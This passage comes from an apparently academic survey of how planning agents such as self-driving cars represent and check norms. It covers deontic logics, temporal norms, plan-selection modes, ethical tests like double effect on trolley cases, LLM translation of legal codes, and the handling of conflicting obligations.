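In the best world overall, he goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't. So all three norms are true even though he stays at home. This also allows exceptions, because the best worlds with an ambulance may have no cyclist, and then O(*r*|*e*) implies nothing about the case where both are there.

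This approach does not support factual detachment in general. If Jones stays at home, he still has an obligation under this logic to tell his neighbours he is coming, because he does so in the best world overall. Supporters therefore usually allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Once the last train has left without him, Jones can no longer go, so he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Doe can still refrain from killing, so he never gets an obligation to kill gently.

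This restriction suits a planning agent fairly well, because its world model already separates facts that its actions can change from facts that they can't. The car can't change the fact that an ambulance is behind it, so it can detach the obligation to move right. But the car controls whether it moves right, so it should not derive new duties from its own likely choice.

### Weaker logics and logics of rules

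Another response is to remove axioms. Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic keeps inheritance and a ban on obligatory contradictions, but drops distribution, necessitation and the no-conflicts axiom. Its possible-worlds semantics gives each world a list of obligatory propositions, and O*p* is true at a world if *p* is on its list. Chisholm's derivation then fails at line 5. But Jones still has the obligations O*g*, O(*g* → *t*) and O¬*t*, which he cannot all meet, and the logic does not determine which he should drop.

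The logic also blocks harmless inferences. If the agent ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if it visits him, it can no longer conclude that it ought to give Tom the letter. The logic still allows Ross's inference, which needs only inheritance. A still weaker system, E, drops inheritance too and lets the agent replace a formula only with a logically equivalent one. But in E, an obligation to stop and call for help no longer implies an obligation to stop.

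Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and a requirement, rather than as a sentence that is true or false. A command such as "Move right!" is neither true nor false, which makes it puzzling how one norm could logically follow from another. The program takes the known facts as input, finds every pair whose condition follows from them, and returns the requirements as output, so factual detachment is built in.

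For Jones the pairs are (always, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), and the input is ¬*g*. The program outputs *g* and ¬*t*. If it also feeds its output back in as input, *g* triggers *t*, and the contradiction between *t* and ¬*t* reappears. The constrained version of the logic keeps only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. That removes (always, *g*), because *g* contradicts the fact that Jones stays at home, and leaves ¬*t* as the output.

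In *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic*, Li, Yu and van der Torre replace a different rule, strengthening of the input, which extends a norm to any narrower condition. For example, it derives "if Jones doesn't go, he ought to go" from "Jones ought to go". Their replacement is a weak form of rational monotony, a principle from nonmonotonic logic. In its usual form, the principle extends a conclusion to a narrower case only if the existing rules do not already suggest that the case does not hold.

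A drawback of input/output logic is that an obligation cannot be embedded in a larger sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how to express "it is permissible that *p* is obligatory" or a belief that murder is wrong. This seems a minor limitation for a car with a fixed list of norms, but it would matter more for an agent that has to reason about which norms people accept.

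Default rules are the fix closest to the programs described so far, because they treat norms the way answer set programming treats inertia. A norm applies unless something defeats it. John Horty developed this idea using priorities between rules. A rule becomes active when its condition holds, and it is defeated if a stronger active rule supports the opposite conclusion.

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025), each norm has a condition, a conclusion and its own set of constraints. Every line of a proof carries two lists, one of formulas that must follow from the premises and one of formulas that must not. For example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. "Praying" and "male" go on the first list and "night" on the second. If "night" follows from the premises, the derivation no longer counts as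 a proof. The method also handles uncertain conditions. If Mary is an adult, it follows by default that she has a job, and therefore that she ought to fill in a tax form. Both conclusions are withdrawn if she turns out to be a student.

Piazza and Sabatini rework Chisholm's puzzle with a manager who ought to review a budget, ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. They require every obligation to be consistent with the facts. If she does not review the budget, it follows in their system that she ought not to submit it, but it no longer follows that she ought to review it. That obligation holds only when the facts are left out. An agent that worked out its duties from the facts alone would therefore see nothing wrong with her failure to review the budget. To detect the violation, it must also keep the original norm and check the outcome against it.

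The designer also has to maintain exceptions. In another example, one ought not to kill a dog named Fido but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. To give the specific norm priority, Piazza and Sabatini write its condition into the general norm as an exception. They prove that adding a norm never removes an obligation the system could already derive, so the new norm does not override the old one by itself. The designer has to compare norms in pairs, and 100 norms make 4,950 pairs.

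One of their optional rules shows how easily a plausible inference can go too far. It allows an obligation to cycle to be derived from "one ought not to pollute" and "cyclists don't pollute". The same reasoning gives obligations to walk and to stay at home.

### Norms over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express "until" and "within three minutes", which none of the logics above can in the forms given here. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way to state what a program must do as it runs. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states, such as the one a plan produces. "Always *p*" means that *p* holds now and at every later moment, "eventually *p*" that it holds now or at some later moment, and "next *p*" that it holds one step later. "*p* until *q*" means that *q* becomes true at some point and *p* holds at every moment before that.

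The shelter norm in the table comes from *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Here *s* means that the team has detected a shock, and *b* means that the team starts building a shelter.

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never be on the right when a cyclist is there | always ¬(*r* ∧ *c*) |
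| Do not start a shelter within three time units of a shock | always (*s* → (next ¬*b* ∧ next next ¬*b* ∧ next next next ¬*b*)) |
| After moving right for an ambulance, stay there until it has passed | always ((*e* ∧ *r*) → (*r* until *p*)) |

When the car moved right with the cyclist beside it, the car was on the right at time 1 and the ambulance had passed by time 2. That sequence meets the ambulance norm but violates the cyclist norm. If the ambulance turns off into a side street and never passes, the car violates the ambulance norm however long it waits. The designer can fix this flaw with a weaker "until", which does not require the ambulance ever to pass.

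The agent cannot check these three norms by looking at the final state. For example, a finished shelter looks the same whether the team started it two or five time units after the shock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes process norms, which concern the states along the way, from goal norms, which concern the end state. "The ambulance must get through" is a goal norm, and the agent can check it at the end because the model keeps the fact that the ambulance has passed.

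As in an MDP, the designer can store the relevant part of the past in the state. For the shelter norm, a counter that runs from three down to zero after a shock is enough, though it multiplies the number of states by four. Programs can automatically build such additions to the state from any LTL formula, but a long formula may need a very large addition.

Small differences in wording change the formula. Another norm in the earthquake example requires the team to stop distributing water for two time units once it detects poison. Let *w* mean that water distribution is running. "For two time units" becomes next ¬*w* ∧ next next ¬*w*. "Within two time units" would replace the ∧ with ∨, which would let the team distribute poisoned water for one more step before stopping.

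Shams and colleagues let a prohibition cover either starting an action before the deadline or both starting and finishing it by then. Under the second reading, the shelter norm would forbid nothing, because building a shelter takes four time units and the deadline is three. Deadlines matter for obligations too, since an agent that must "eventually" return a book can put it off forever without ever violating the norm.

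LTL has no operator for obligation, so a formula only divides sequences into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Contrary-to-duty norms work if the designer keeps the formulas separate. For example, two norms might be "never hurt a cyclist" and "if a cyclist is hurt, eventually call for help". A car that has hurt a cyclist violates one norm if it calls for help and both if it never does. If the designer joins the norms into one formula with "and", the car violates that formula whether or not it calls, so it has no reason to call.

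### Choices left to the designer

A norm can apply to what the agent does or to the outcome. "Jane ought not to light the candle" is about her act, and she can comply by doing nothing. "Jane ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit" may require her to lock the candle away so that nobody else lights it. A car with the norm "do not hit cyclists" only has to drive carefully, while a car with the norm "no cyclist may be hurt" might have to block another driver.

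Norms on acts are easier to check, and Shams and colleagues use only those. Norms on outcomes cover actions the designer did not think of, but they can lead to bad choices if the agent looks only at the best results. In an example of Horty's, an agent with $5 can keep it or gamble it. If it gambles, it either wins another $5 or loses everything. The best outcomes are those where the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that the agent gambles, but it doesn't follow that the agent ought to gamble.

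The designer also has to decide whether a norm is strict or defeasible, which is separate from whether the agent can violate it. A defeasible norm stops applying when an exception holds, so acting against it then is not a violation. In Shams and colleagues' system, the agent may build the shelter too early for a penalty of 5, or fail to stop the water for a penalty of 10, but the norm still applies and the agent violates it. If the designer writes an exception as a violation with a small penalty, or a violation as an exception, the agent will have a wrong record of what it did.

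Whoever formalizes the norms must also decide what counts as permitted. Standard deontic logic treats anything not forbidden as permitted, so it cannot represent gaps in the law. For example, before any legislature had dealt with websites that store people's search data, the practice was arguably neither forbidden nor permitted. In *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre study the distinction between weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, and strong permission, which a norm explicitly grants.

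An agent still has to act when no norm applies. Shams and colleagues let their agent do anything that no norm prohibits. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) implements both this rule, called permissive closure, and prohibitive closure, under which the agent may do only what a norm permits. Olson's SocialBot handles personal information, and it refuses to tell one user what a second user likes if the second user considers that impermissible. Prohibitive closure seems sensible for such a program, but a car would need a norm permitting even routine actions, such as switching on its wipers.

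### From words to formulas

Even a perfect notation leaves the meaning of its terms open. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called this the open texture of language. General terms have a core of clear cases and a fringe where someone has to decide. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so the doubt comes from the purpose of the rule rather than from the word.

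The formula F(*vehicle* ∧ *in park*) leaves these cases to the world model, which has to classify each object as a vehicle or not. If the designer wants to let ambulances in, classifying them as non-vehicles would work for the park, but it would also exempt them from every other norm about vehicles, such as the duty to have working brakes. Adding an exception to the park norm is safer, though it covers only the cases that somebody thought of.

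Experienced coders can translate only about four or five pages of legal text a day by hand. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work, using part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies, split into 22 passages. The models had to translate the text into defeasible deontic logic, a relative of the default logics above. In this logic, a conclusion stands only if each applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger rule.

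They compared the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o trained on 44 other passages from the same code best balanced accuracy and coverage. Of the 45 rules it produced, 36 (80 per cent) matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion. These matches covered 69 per cent of the experts' rules. All the models tested are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better.

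In the final comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Most of their errors were in the conditions, where they included too many facts, too few or the wrong ones. They also mishandled cross-references. For example, one clause lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable term for "has complied with clause (c)" but did not use it when they translated clause (c), so the program could never establish that the company had complied with that clause.

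Omissions can be just as harmful. The same clause forbids closing a complaint except in four cases. Horner and colleagues describe a translation that includes the four permissions but omits the prohibition. Under permissive closure, that translation would let the company close any complaint at any time.

Some correct answers were counted as errors. The code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The experts had left this out, so models that included it lost marks.

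The experts' version is only one reading. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Working separately, they agreed on the meaning of about 3 per cent of the rules. Agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent after they settled on a common vocabulary. The best models matched one team's translation more closely than these coders matched each other, although the models translated a different text and had seen examples of that team's work. Only a court can decide which reading of a law is authoritative, and courts rule only on disputed provisions.

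## Comparing outcomes with the norms and choosing an action

Once the agent has a world model and a set of norms that a program can check, it can compare its plans with the norms and choose a plan. The choice is easiest when the agent knows every relevant fact and at least one plan violates no norms. Even then, different selection rules can lead to different actions.

### Recording violations

The matching step takes a list of candidate plans and returns a list of violations for each one:

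1. Starting from the current state, derive the state after each action in the plan, including the effects of exogenous events.
2. At each step, find the norms that apply.
3. Test each of these norms. The plan violates a prohibition if it contains the forbidden act or reaches the forbidden state. It violates an obligation if the required act or state is missing when it is due.
4. Record each violation, with the norm and the time.

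Suppose an ambulance is behind the car and a cyclist is to its right, but the car can now also drive ahead of the cyclist. One norm forbids the car from being on the right when a cyclist is there, and the other requires it to be on the right within two steps.

| Plan | Time 1 | Time 2 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, then stay | On the right, cyclist there | On the right, cyclist there | Cyclist norm, from time 1 |
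| Stay for both steps | In the middle | In the middle | Ambulance norm, at time 2 |
| Drive ahead, then move right | In the middle, cyclist behind | On the right, cyclist behind | None |

When the car could only move right or stay, and had to act at once, each option violated a norm. With one more action and a little more time, it could meet both norms. So an agent should search for other plans before it concludes that it cannot comply.

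Answer set programming can do the recording as well as the planning. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give every norm a label so that the program can report which one a plan violates. Simplified, their rules are:

```
violates(R,I) :- applies(R,I), forbids(R,A), occurs(A,I).
violates(R,I) :- applies(R,I), requires(R,A), not occurs(A,I).
```

Here *R* is the norm's label, *A* is an act, and *I* is the time. In one example, a car passes a "Do not enter" sign at 45 mph and drives down a street with a limit of 15 mph. The program records two violations for this single act, where an earlier version would have counted one bad action.

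The agent should finish the comparison before it starts to act. Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, point out that even partly carrying out a plan can lead to foreseeable violations. If a car pulls out to overtake before checking whether it can get back into its lane, every remaining option may be illegal.

### Selecting among the plans that comply

The simplest selection rule that uses both the norms and the goal is filter-then-optimise. The agent discards every plan with a violation and takes the best of the rest. If *V*(*π*) is the set of violations recorded for plan *π*, and *c*(*π*) is its cost, such as its number of steps, the rule is:

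choose the plan with the smallest *c*(*π*) among those that reach the goal and have *V*(*π*) = ∅

A lower cost cannot make up for a violation. An agent that added costs and violations into one total might instead break a minor norm to save a lot of time.

A designer may also want the agent to prefer acts that the norms explicitly permit. In *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Inclezan, Harders and Tummala divide acts into three classes. An act is explicitly permitted if a permission for it follows from the norms, prohibited if a prohibition follows, and unaddressed if neither does. The division works only if the norms are unambiguous. If one default rule permits an act and another forbids it, and neither has priority, the program has two answer sets and the act belongs to none of the classes.

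In their example, an agent in room 1 wants to reach room 3. It has at least four plans:

| Plan | Rooms entered | Steps | Status of the acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | All explicitly permitted |
| B | 4, 5, 2, 3 | 4 | Three explicitly permitted, one unaddressed |
| C | 2, 3 | 2 | None prohibited, at least one unaddressed |
| D | 2, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | At least one prohibited |

An agent that accepts the first compliant plan it finds could choose A, B or C, depending on its search order. Filter-then-optimise removes D and selects C, the shortest of the remaining plans.

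Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, defined three selection rules, which they call behaviour modes. The Safe mode rejects every plan with a violation, then maximises the percentage of explicitly permitted acts, and uses length only to break ties. The Normal mode also rejects violations, but it puts length before the percentage. The Risky mode takes the shortest plan and ignores the norms. In a solver's language, the Safe mode needs about three lines:

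```
:- violations(N), N > 0.
#maximize{N@2 : percent_permitted(N)}.
#minimize{N@1 : length(N)}.
```

The first line rejects plans with violations, and the number after each `@` is that aim's priority. Swapping the 1 and the 2 turns Safe into Normal. In the rooms example, Safe selects A, while Normal and Risky both select C. If a forbidden door also led straight from room 1 to room 3, Risky would use it but Normal would not.

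Because the Safe mode uses a percentage, adding pointless permitted acts can improve a plan's score. A plan with one permitted and one unaddressed act scores 50 per cent, and two more permitted acts raise it to 75. This happened in one of Inclezan and colleagues' tests, where an agent in a mode much like Safe took ten steps instead of four, only to unlock a door, which the norms explicitly permitted. Minimising the number of unaddressed acts would be better, because extra permitted acts do not reduce that number.

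Plans can differ greatly between modes. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Glaze and Inclezan (2025) simulated a mining robot that was required to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine squares. They added a norm that keeps the Safe robot on low-risk squares and another that keeps the Normal robot off high-risk ones. The Safe robot needed 14 steps and the Normal robot 12. The Risky robot needed only 7, partly because it collected the silver first. A human controller can change the mode partway through, and the robot makes a new plan from that point without judging its earlier acts by the new mode.

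The Risky mode is meant for emergencies such as rescues, and for simulating people who ignore rules. It handles emergencies crudely because it suspends every norm at once. In one traffic scenario, a Risky car drove on while pedestrians were crossing. Tummala and Inclezan's emergency mode prioritizes speed but still makes the car stop for pedestrians. A designer could get a similar result by writing emergency exceptions into particular norms and keeping the others in force.

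### Ethical principles as tests on one model

Besides specific norms like those in a traffic code, a designer can also have the agent test plans against a general ethical principle. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) does this with an ordinary planning model and a function *u* that gives each act and each fact a negative number if it is bad, a positive number if it is good and zero if it is neutral. The utility of a state, *u*(*s*), is the sum of the numbers for all the facts true in it.

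Take a plan with acts *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ that ends in state *s*ₙ. It passes the utilitarian test if no reachable state is better:

*u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′

It passes the deontological test, which judges acts by what they are rather than by what they lead to, if none of its acts is bad in itself:

*u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every act *a*ᵢ in the plan

The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, accepts some harm as a side effect but never as a means. A plan passes this test if it meets five conditions:

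1. It passes the deontological test.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. *u*(*s*ₙ) > 0, so the good in the final state outweighs the bad.

To check the fourth condition, the program deletes the bad fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions and runs the plan again. If the goal then fails for any choice of actions, the bad fact was a means.

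Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, the agent can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a man into its path. The goal in both cases is for the five to survive. Their survival has a value of 5 and their death −5, while the one man's survival has a value of 1 and his death −1. The act of pulling the lever is neutral, but the act of pushing the man has a value of −1.

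| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the final state | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Utility if the agent does nothing | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Utilitarian test | Passes | Passes |
| Deontological test | Passes | Fails |
| Double effect, condition 1 | Met | Not met |
| Double effect, conditions 2 and 3 | Met | Met |
| Double effect, condition 4 | Met | Not met |
| Double effect, condition 5 | Met | Met |
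| Double effect overall | Passes | Fails |

In the switch case, deleting the man's death still leaves the five alive, because the trolley is on the other track. In the footbridge case, deleting the fact that the man is dead on the track leaves him on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means to saving them.

The deontological verdict comes from the negative number the designer assigned to pushing. The program uses the causal structure to work out whether the action meets the fourth condition, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the facts. The model treats "dead on the track" as a single fact. If the man's death and his position were separate facts, deleting the death would leave a living man in front of the trolley. By the model's rules he would still stop it, so his death would count as a side effect. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem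 of closeness.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, largely avoid this problem by removing the person instead of the death. Their program deletes every statement that mentions anything involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Pulling the lever still saves the others if the man on the side track is removed, but nothing stops the trolley if the man on the bridge is removed. In their simulations of both cases, with two people in danger instead of five, pushing the man failed only the condition that the harm must not be a means to the good effect. Each simulation took at most about 1.1 seconds. They admit that their definition gives unintuitive results when the good and harmful effects involve the same object, since deleting it can remove both effects.

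They also require access to the agent's intentions. Suppose that two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, only that car violates the doctrine. Nobody could tell the two apart without information about their intentions. A planner with an explicit goal largely solves this problem, because the goal shows what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but have not automated it.

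### Permissibility as model checking

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library that makes ethical judgments using a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true in a given model. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) represents a situation by the available actions, their consequences, the agent's intentions and a number for how good or bad each thing is. Each ethical principle is a formula, and an action is permissible under a principle if the formula is true for that action. The designer can therefore change the principle without changing the model.

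The causal part of the model consists of short equations. In one case, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. The variable *a* means that they throw him. The boat sinks if not *a*, he dies if *a* or if the boat sinks, and the other three die if the boat sinks. HERA's version of double effect permits throwing him because he would die either way, so the act does not count as a cause of his death. The same but-for test implied that neither polluter was a cause in the lake case, and its verdict is just as doubtful here. In another case, a care robot falsely tells an old man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The utilitarian test permits the lie because it improves his health. Double effect forbids it because his false belief is the means to that improvement.

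HERA's designers prefer to test a plan against several principles rather than one. A plan that passes all of them may be acceptable to more people, and a robot can ask a human for advice when the principles conflict. This approach is sensible, but it gives the agent no answer if nobody is available to ask.

Model checking also helps explain a choice, because the program can find which part of a formula made the whole formula false. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, let a user suggest a change to a plan, such as having the care robot beg the man to exercise instead of lying to him. Their system makes the planner follow the suggestion, tests the old and new plans under the same principle and reports the difference. Here, it explains that the first plan is impermissible because lying is bad, while the second is permissible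 because begging is not. They had not yet tested whether users find such explanations helpful.

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) tests eight principles on one model. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Thirty of the patients cured by Gamma survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. If curing is good and killing is bad, the utilitarian test selects Gamma, with a net gain of 20. The doctrine of double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means. A rule against killing forbids all three.

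They then replaced this account of what is good with one based on the right to life, so that every patient whom the treatment does not kill counts in its favour. Alpha now scores 80 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, and the utilitarian test selects Alpha. The agent's choice therefore depends as much on the values a designer puts in as on the principle. The case also shows that some principles do not always select a single action. A test that picks the best option always leaves at least one, but a test that judges each option separately may reject them all or leave several.

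The tests also differ in how hard they are to run. For the deontological test, the program only has to read through the plan once. For double effect, it may have to delete the harm from every combination of the actions that produce it, and 20 such actions give 1,048,576 combinations. Lindner and colleagues prove that the double effect test is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, because the program has to establish that no other plan reaches a better state. Specific norms on acts have a practical advantage because they are about as easy to check as the deontological test.

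### Acts and effects that no norm mentions

How an agent treats acts that its norms don't address can determine whether it reaches its goal. Inclezan and colleagues tested a car in eleven traffic scenarios and found no plan that consisted only of explicitly permitted acts. They had expected this, since norms mostly state what is forbidden. Under prohibitive closure, which forbids unaddressed acts, the car would never have reached its destination. The Safe mode is a compromise between prohibitive and permissive closure, because the agent may perform unaddressed acts but tries to avoid them.

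Side effects are a harder problem, because even an explicitly permitted act can have bad ones. Suppose the road is flooded and moving right drenches a pedestrian. If no norm mentions drenching people, the agent records no violation. The ethical tests have the same gap, because a fact that nobody has marked as bad adds nothing to the total. Berreby and colleagues' program likewise permits any act it has not shown to be impermissible.

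Norms about outcomes, unlike norms about actions, also cover actions nobody thought of. Lindner and colleagues formalize a do-no-harm test. A plan fails the test if it ends in some harm that leaving out part of the plan would have avoided. The test misses kinds of harm that nobody marked as bad or that the world model cannot represent.

The test also checks only the final state, so a plan that injures a cyclist and later heals him would pass. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues suggest recording the harm permanently in the state, but the designer has to remember to do so.

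### Plans that keep only the letter of a norm

A planner can comply with every norm and still defeat the norms' purpose. In Inclezan and colleagues' traffic tests, some plans had the car drive at 5 mph on a street with a limit of 25. The norm only set a maximum speed, and the planner ranked plans by their number of steps, so driving slowly did not make a plan rank lower. On a real road, this would cause traffic jams and might provoke other drivers into dangerous manoeuvres.

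Tummala and Inclezan address this by also minimising travel time, and report that their car then drives close to the speed limit. However, the time penalties they describe are the same for all speeds up to 35 mph, so they do not favour 25 mph over 5 mph. Finer penalties would correct this but would favour the fastest compliant speed, which is 30 mph on the street in their example because the norm tolerates up to 5 mph above the limit.

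Filter-then-optimise has a general weakness in that it can select plans that exploit gaps in the norms. The planner discards plans that violate the norms, then picks whichever remaining plan scores best on its objective. If a car must stop at red lights and no norm mentions petrol stations, its quickest compliant route may cut across a forecourt to avoid the lights. The planner can find this route simply by minimising travel time, without having evasion of the law as a goal. An agent that accepts the first compliant plan is less likely to choose such a route, but it may still come across one by chance.

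Designers can look for loopholes before the agent goes into use. Inclezan and colleagues propose that policy makers simulate agents in different modes and revise the norms when they see unwanted results. The explicit design helps because anyone can read the plan and see which norm is missing. But simulation reveals only loopholes that occur in the scenarios tested, and each new norm may create others. A norm against driving too slowly, for example, would need exceptions for fog, ice and queues.

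### Doing nothing

An agent can comply with any number of prohibitions on its own acts by doing nothing. For example, doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, even in the switch case, where five people die. A plan with no actions has none to leave out, so no harm in its final state counts as the agent's doing.

In a planner, the goal usually prevents this, because the agent can seldom reach it by doing nothing. But if no compliant plan reaches the goal, the agent has no plan to select. Glaze and Inclezan partly solved this problem by making each ore a separate subgoal, so that the mining robot collects as many as it can. In one scenario, the silver was on a medium-risk square, so the Safe robot collected the gold and then waited indefinitely for a controller to change its mode. Waiting is harmless for a robot in a safe part of a mine and may be what the owner wants, but a car that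 stops on a motorway endangers everyone behind it.

A designer can make inaction a possible violation by adding obligations, such as a duty to let ambulances pass. The agent can check these like any other norm, since its world model also predicts what will happen if it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues formalize a much broader duty, based on the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A plan satisfies this duty only if no other plan would have avoided any of the harm in its final state.

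In the switch case, doing nothing fails this test because pulling the lever would have saved the five, and pulling the lever fails because doing nothing would have saved the one. The footbridge case has the same result, so under the broader duty the agent has no permissible plan in either case.

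## Choosing when norms conflict

An agent that discards every plan that violates a norm has no plan left when all of them do. The car is in this position if it must act at once with an ambulance behind it and a cyclist to its right. It then needs a rule for deciding which norm to violate. Standard deontic logic becomes unusable when two incompatible obligations are in force, so the car also needs a logic that can handle them.

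### What counts as a conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use a definition from the logician Lou Goble. Two obligations conflict if both are in force and the agent cannot meet both:

Conflict(*a*, *b*) ↔ O*a* ∧ O*b* ∧ ¬◇(*a* ∧ *b*)

The sign ◇ means "it is possible that". What is possible depends on the situation, so two norms can conflict on one road but not on another. The car's norms no longer conflict once the car has time to drive ahead of the cyclist.

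This definition covers only conflicts between pairs of norms. If a courier ought to make three deliveries within an hour and each takes 25 minutes, the courier can make any two in time but not all three. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by defining a conflict as a situation in which no plan of any length meets all the agent's norms. Some norms conflict only in a particular starting state, such as one with a cyclist beside the car. Others conflict in every starting state, either because of what the actions can do or because the norms contradict each other outright, and a designer can look for those before the agent goes into use.

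Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, like planning. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the proof, they treat the goal of an ordinary planning problem as the agent's only norm. The agent then faces a conflict exactly when no plan reaches the goal, so a program that detects conflicts could also solve any planning problem.

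The program can compare two given plans in polynomial time by running both through the world model and checking the norms. Establishing that no better plan exists is much harder. An agent with a time limit may therefore conclude that it faces a conflict, and violate a norm, when a longer search would have found a plan that violates none.

The program also needs information about what the norms refer to. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) gives the example of John, who ought to pay in cash and ought to pay by card. These obligations conflict only if they concern the same payment, since John might owe his rent in cash and his taxes by card. The program needs one rule stating that a single payment cannot be made both in cash and by card, and another for deciding when two norms refer to the same payment.

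### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose the car has detached an obligation to move right and an obligation not to move right. Let *d* stand for any statement, such as "the car drives into the river".

1. O*r*, from the ambulance norm.
2. O¬*r*, from the cyclist norm.
3. O(*r* ∧ ¬*r*), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. (*r* ∧ ¬*r*) → *d* is a tautology, because a contradiction implies everything.
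5. O(*r* ∧ ¬*r*) → O*d*, from line 4 by inheritance.
6. O*d*, from lines 3 and 5.

Aggregation is the rule that if two things are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory. It follows from the distribution and necessitation rules of standard deontic logic. In that logic, a single conflict between obligations makes every action obligatory, including both driving into a river and not driving into it. This is called normative explosion.

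To stop the explosion, a logician has to weaken at least one of the steps. *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas* (Straßer, 2010) describes three ways to do this. The first is to reject line 4 by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Many such logics also block the inference from "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" to "*q*", which an agent needs constantly.

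The second option is to give up aggregation, as the weak logic P does. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, interprets P by ranking possible worlds without assuming that any of them is best. Giving up aggregation also has a drawback, which an example of Horty's illustrates. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He evidently ought to perform alternative service, but the usual derivation first combines his two obligations, which requires aggregation.

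The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected aggregation altogether. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers this too crude and makes aggregation depend on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Smith can meet both his obligations, so they combine. The car cannot both move right and not move right, so line 3 fails. But this restriction is not enough if inheritance stays in place. By inheritance, O*r* implies O(*r* ∨ *d*). The car can meet both this obligation and O¬*r* by staying where it is and making *d* true, so the two combine to give O*d*, and the explosion returns.

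Goble's third approach restricts inheritance. If *a* implies *b*, the agent may infer O*b* from O*a* only if *a* is also permitted, meaning there is no obligation to avoid *a*. A contradiction is never permitted, so line 5 fails. The derivation through *r* ∨ *d* also fails, because moving right is not permitted while O¬*r* is in force. However, somebody has to add the permissions by hand, and a badly chosen one can cause the explosion again.

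Straßer's adaptive logic automates this step. It applies inheritance to an obligation on the condition that the obligation is free of conflict, and withdraws the conclusion if the proof later reveals a conflict. In his example, Anne and Bob are drowning and a rescuer can save only one of them. The logic still derives an obligation to save Anne or Bob. Either duty alone implies this obligation, and at least one duty remains usable because the logic assumes no more conflict than the premises require.

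One could also try to explain the conflict away by giving each source of norms its own operator, so that law and conscience could require different things without contradiction. Goble objects in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* that Smith's case then becomes unsolvable. The law requires him to fight or serve, his conscience forbids him to fight, and neither alone requires him to serve. He needs a common "ought" to decide what to do, and conflicts can arise within that "ought" too.

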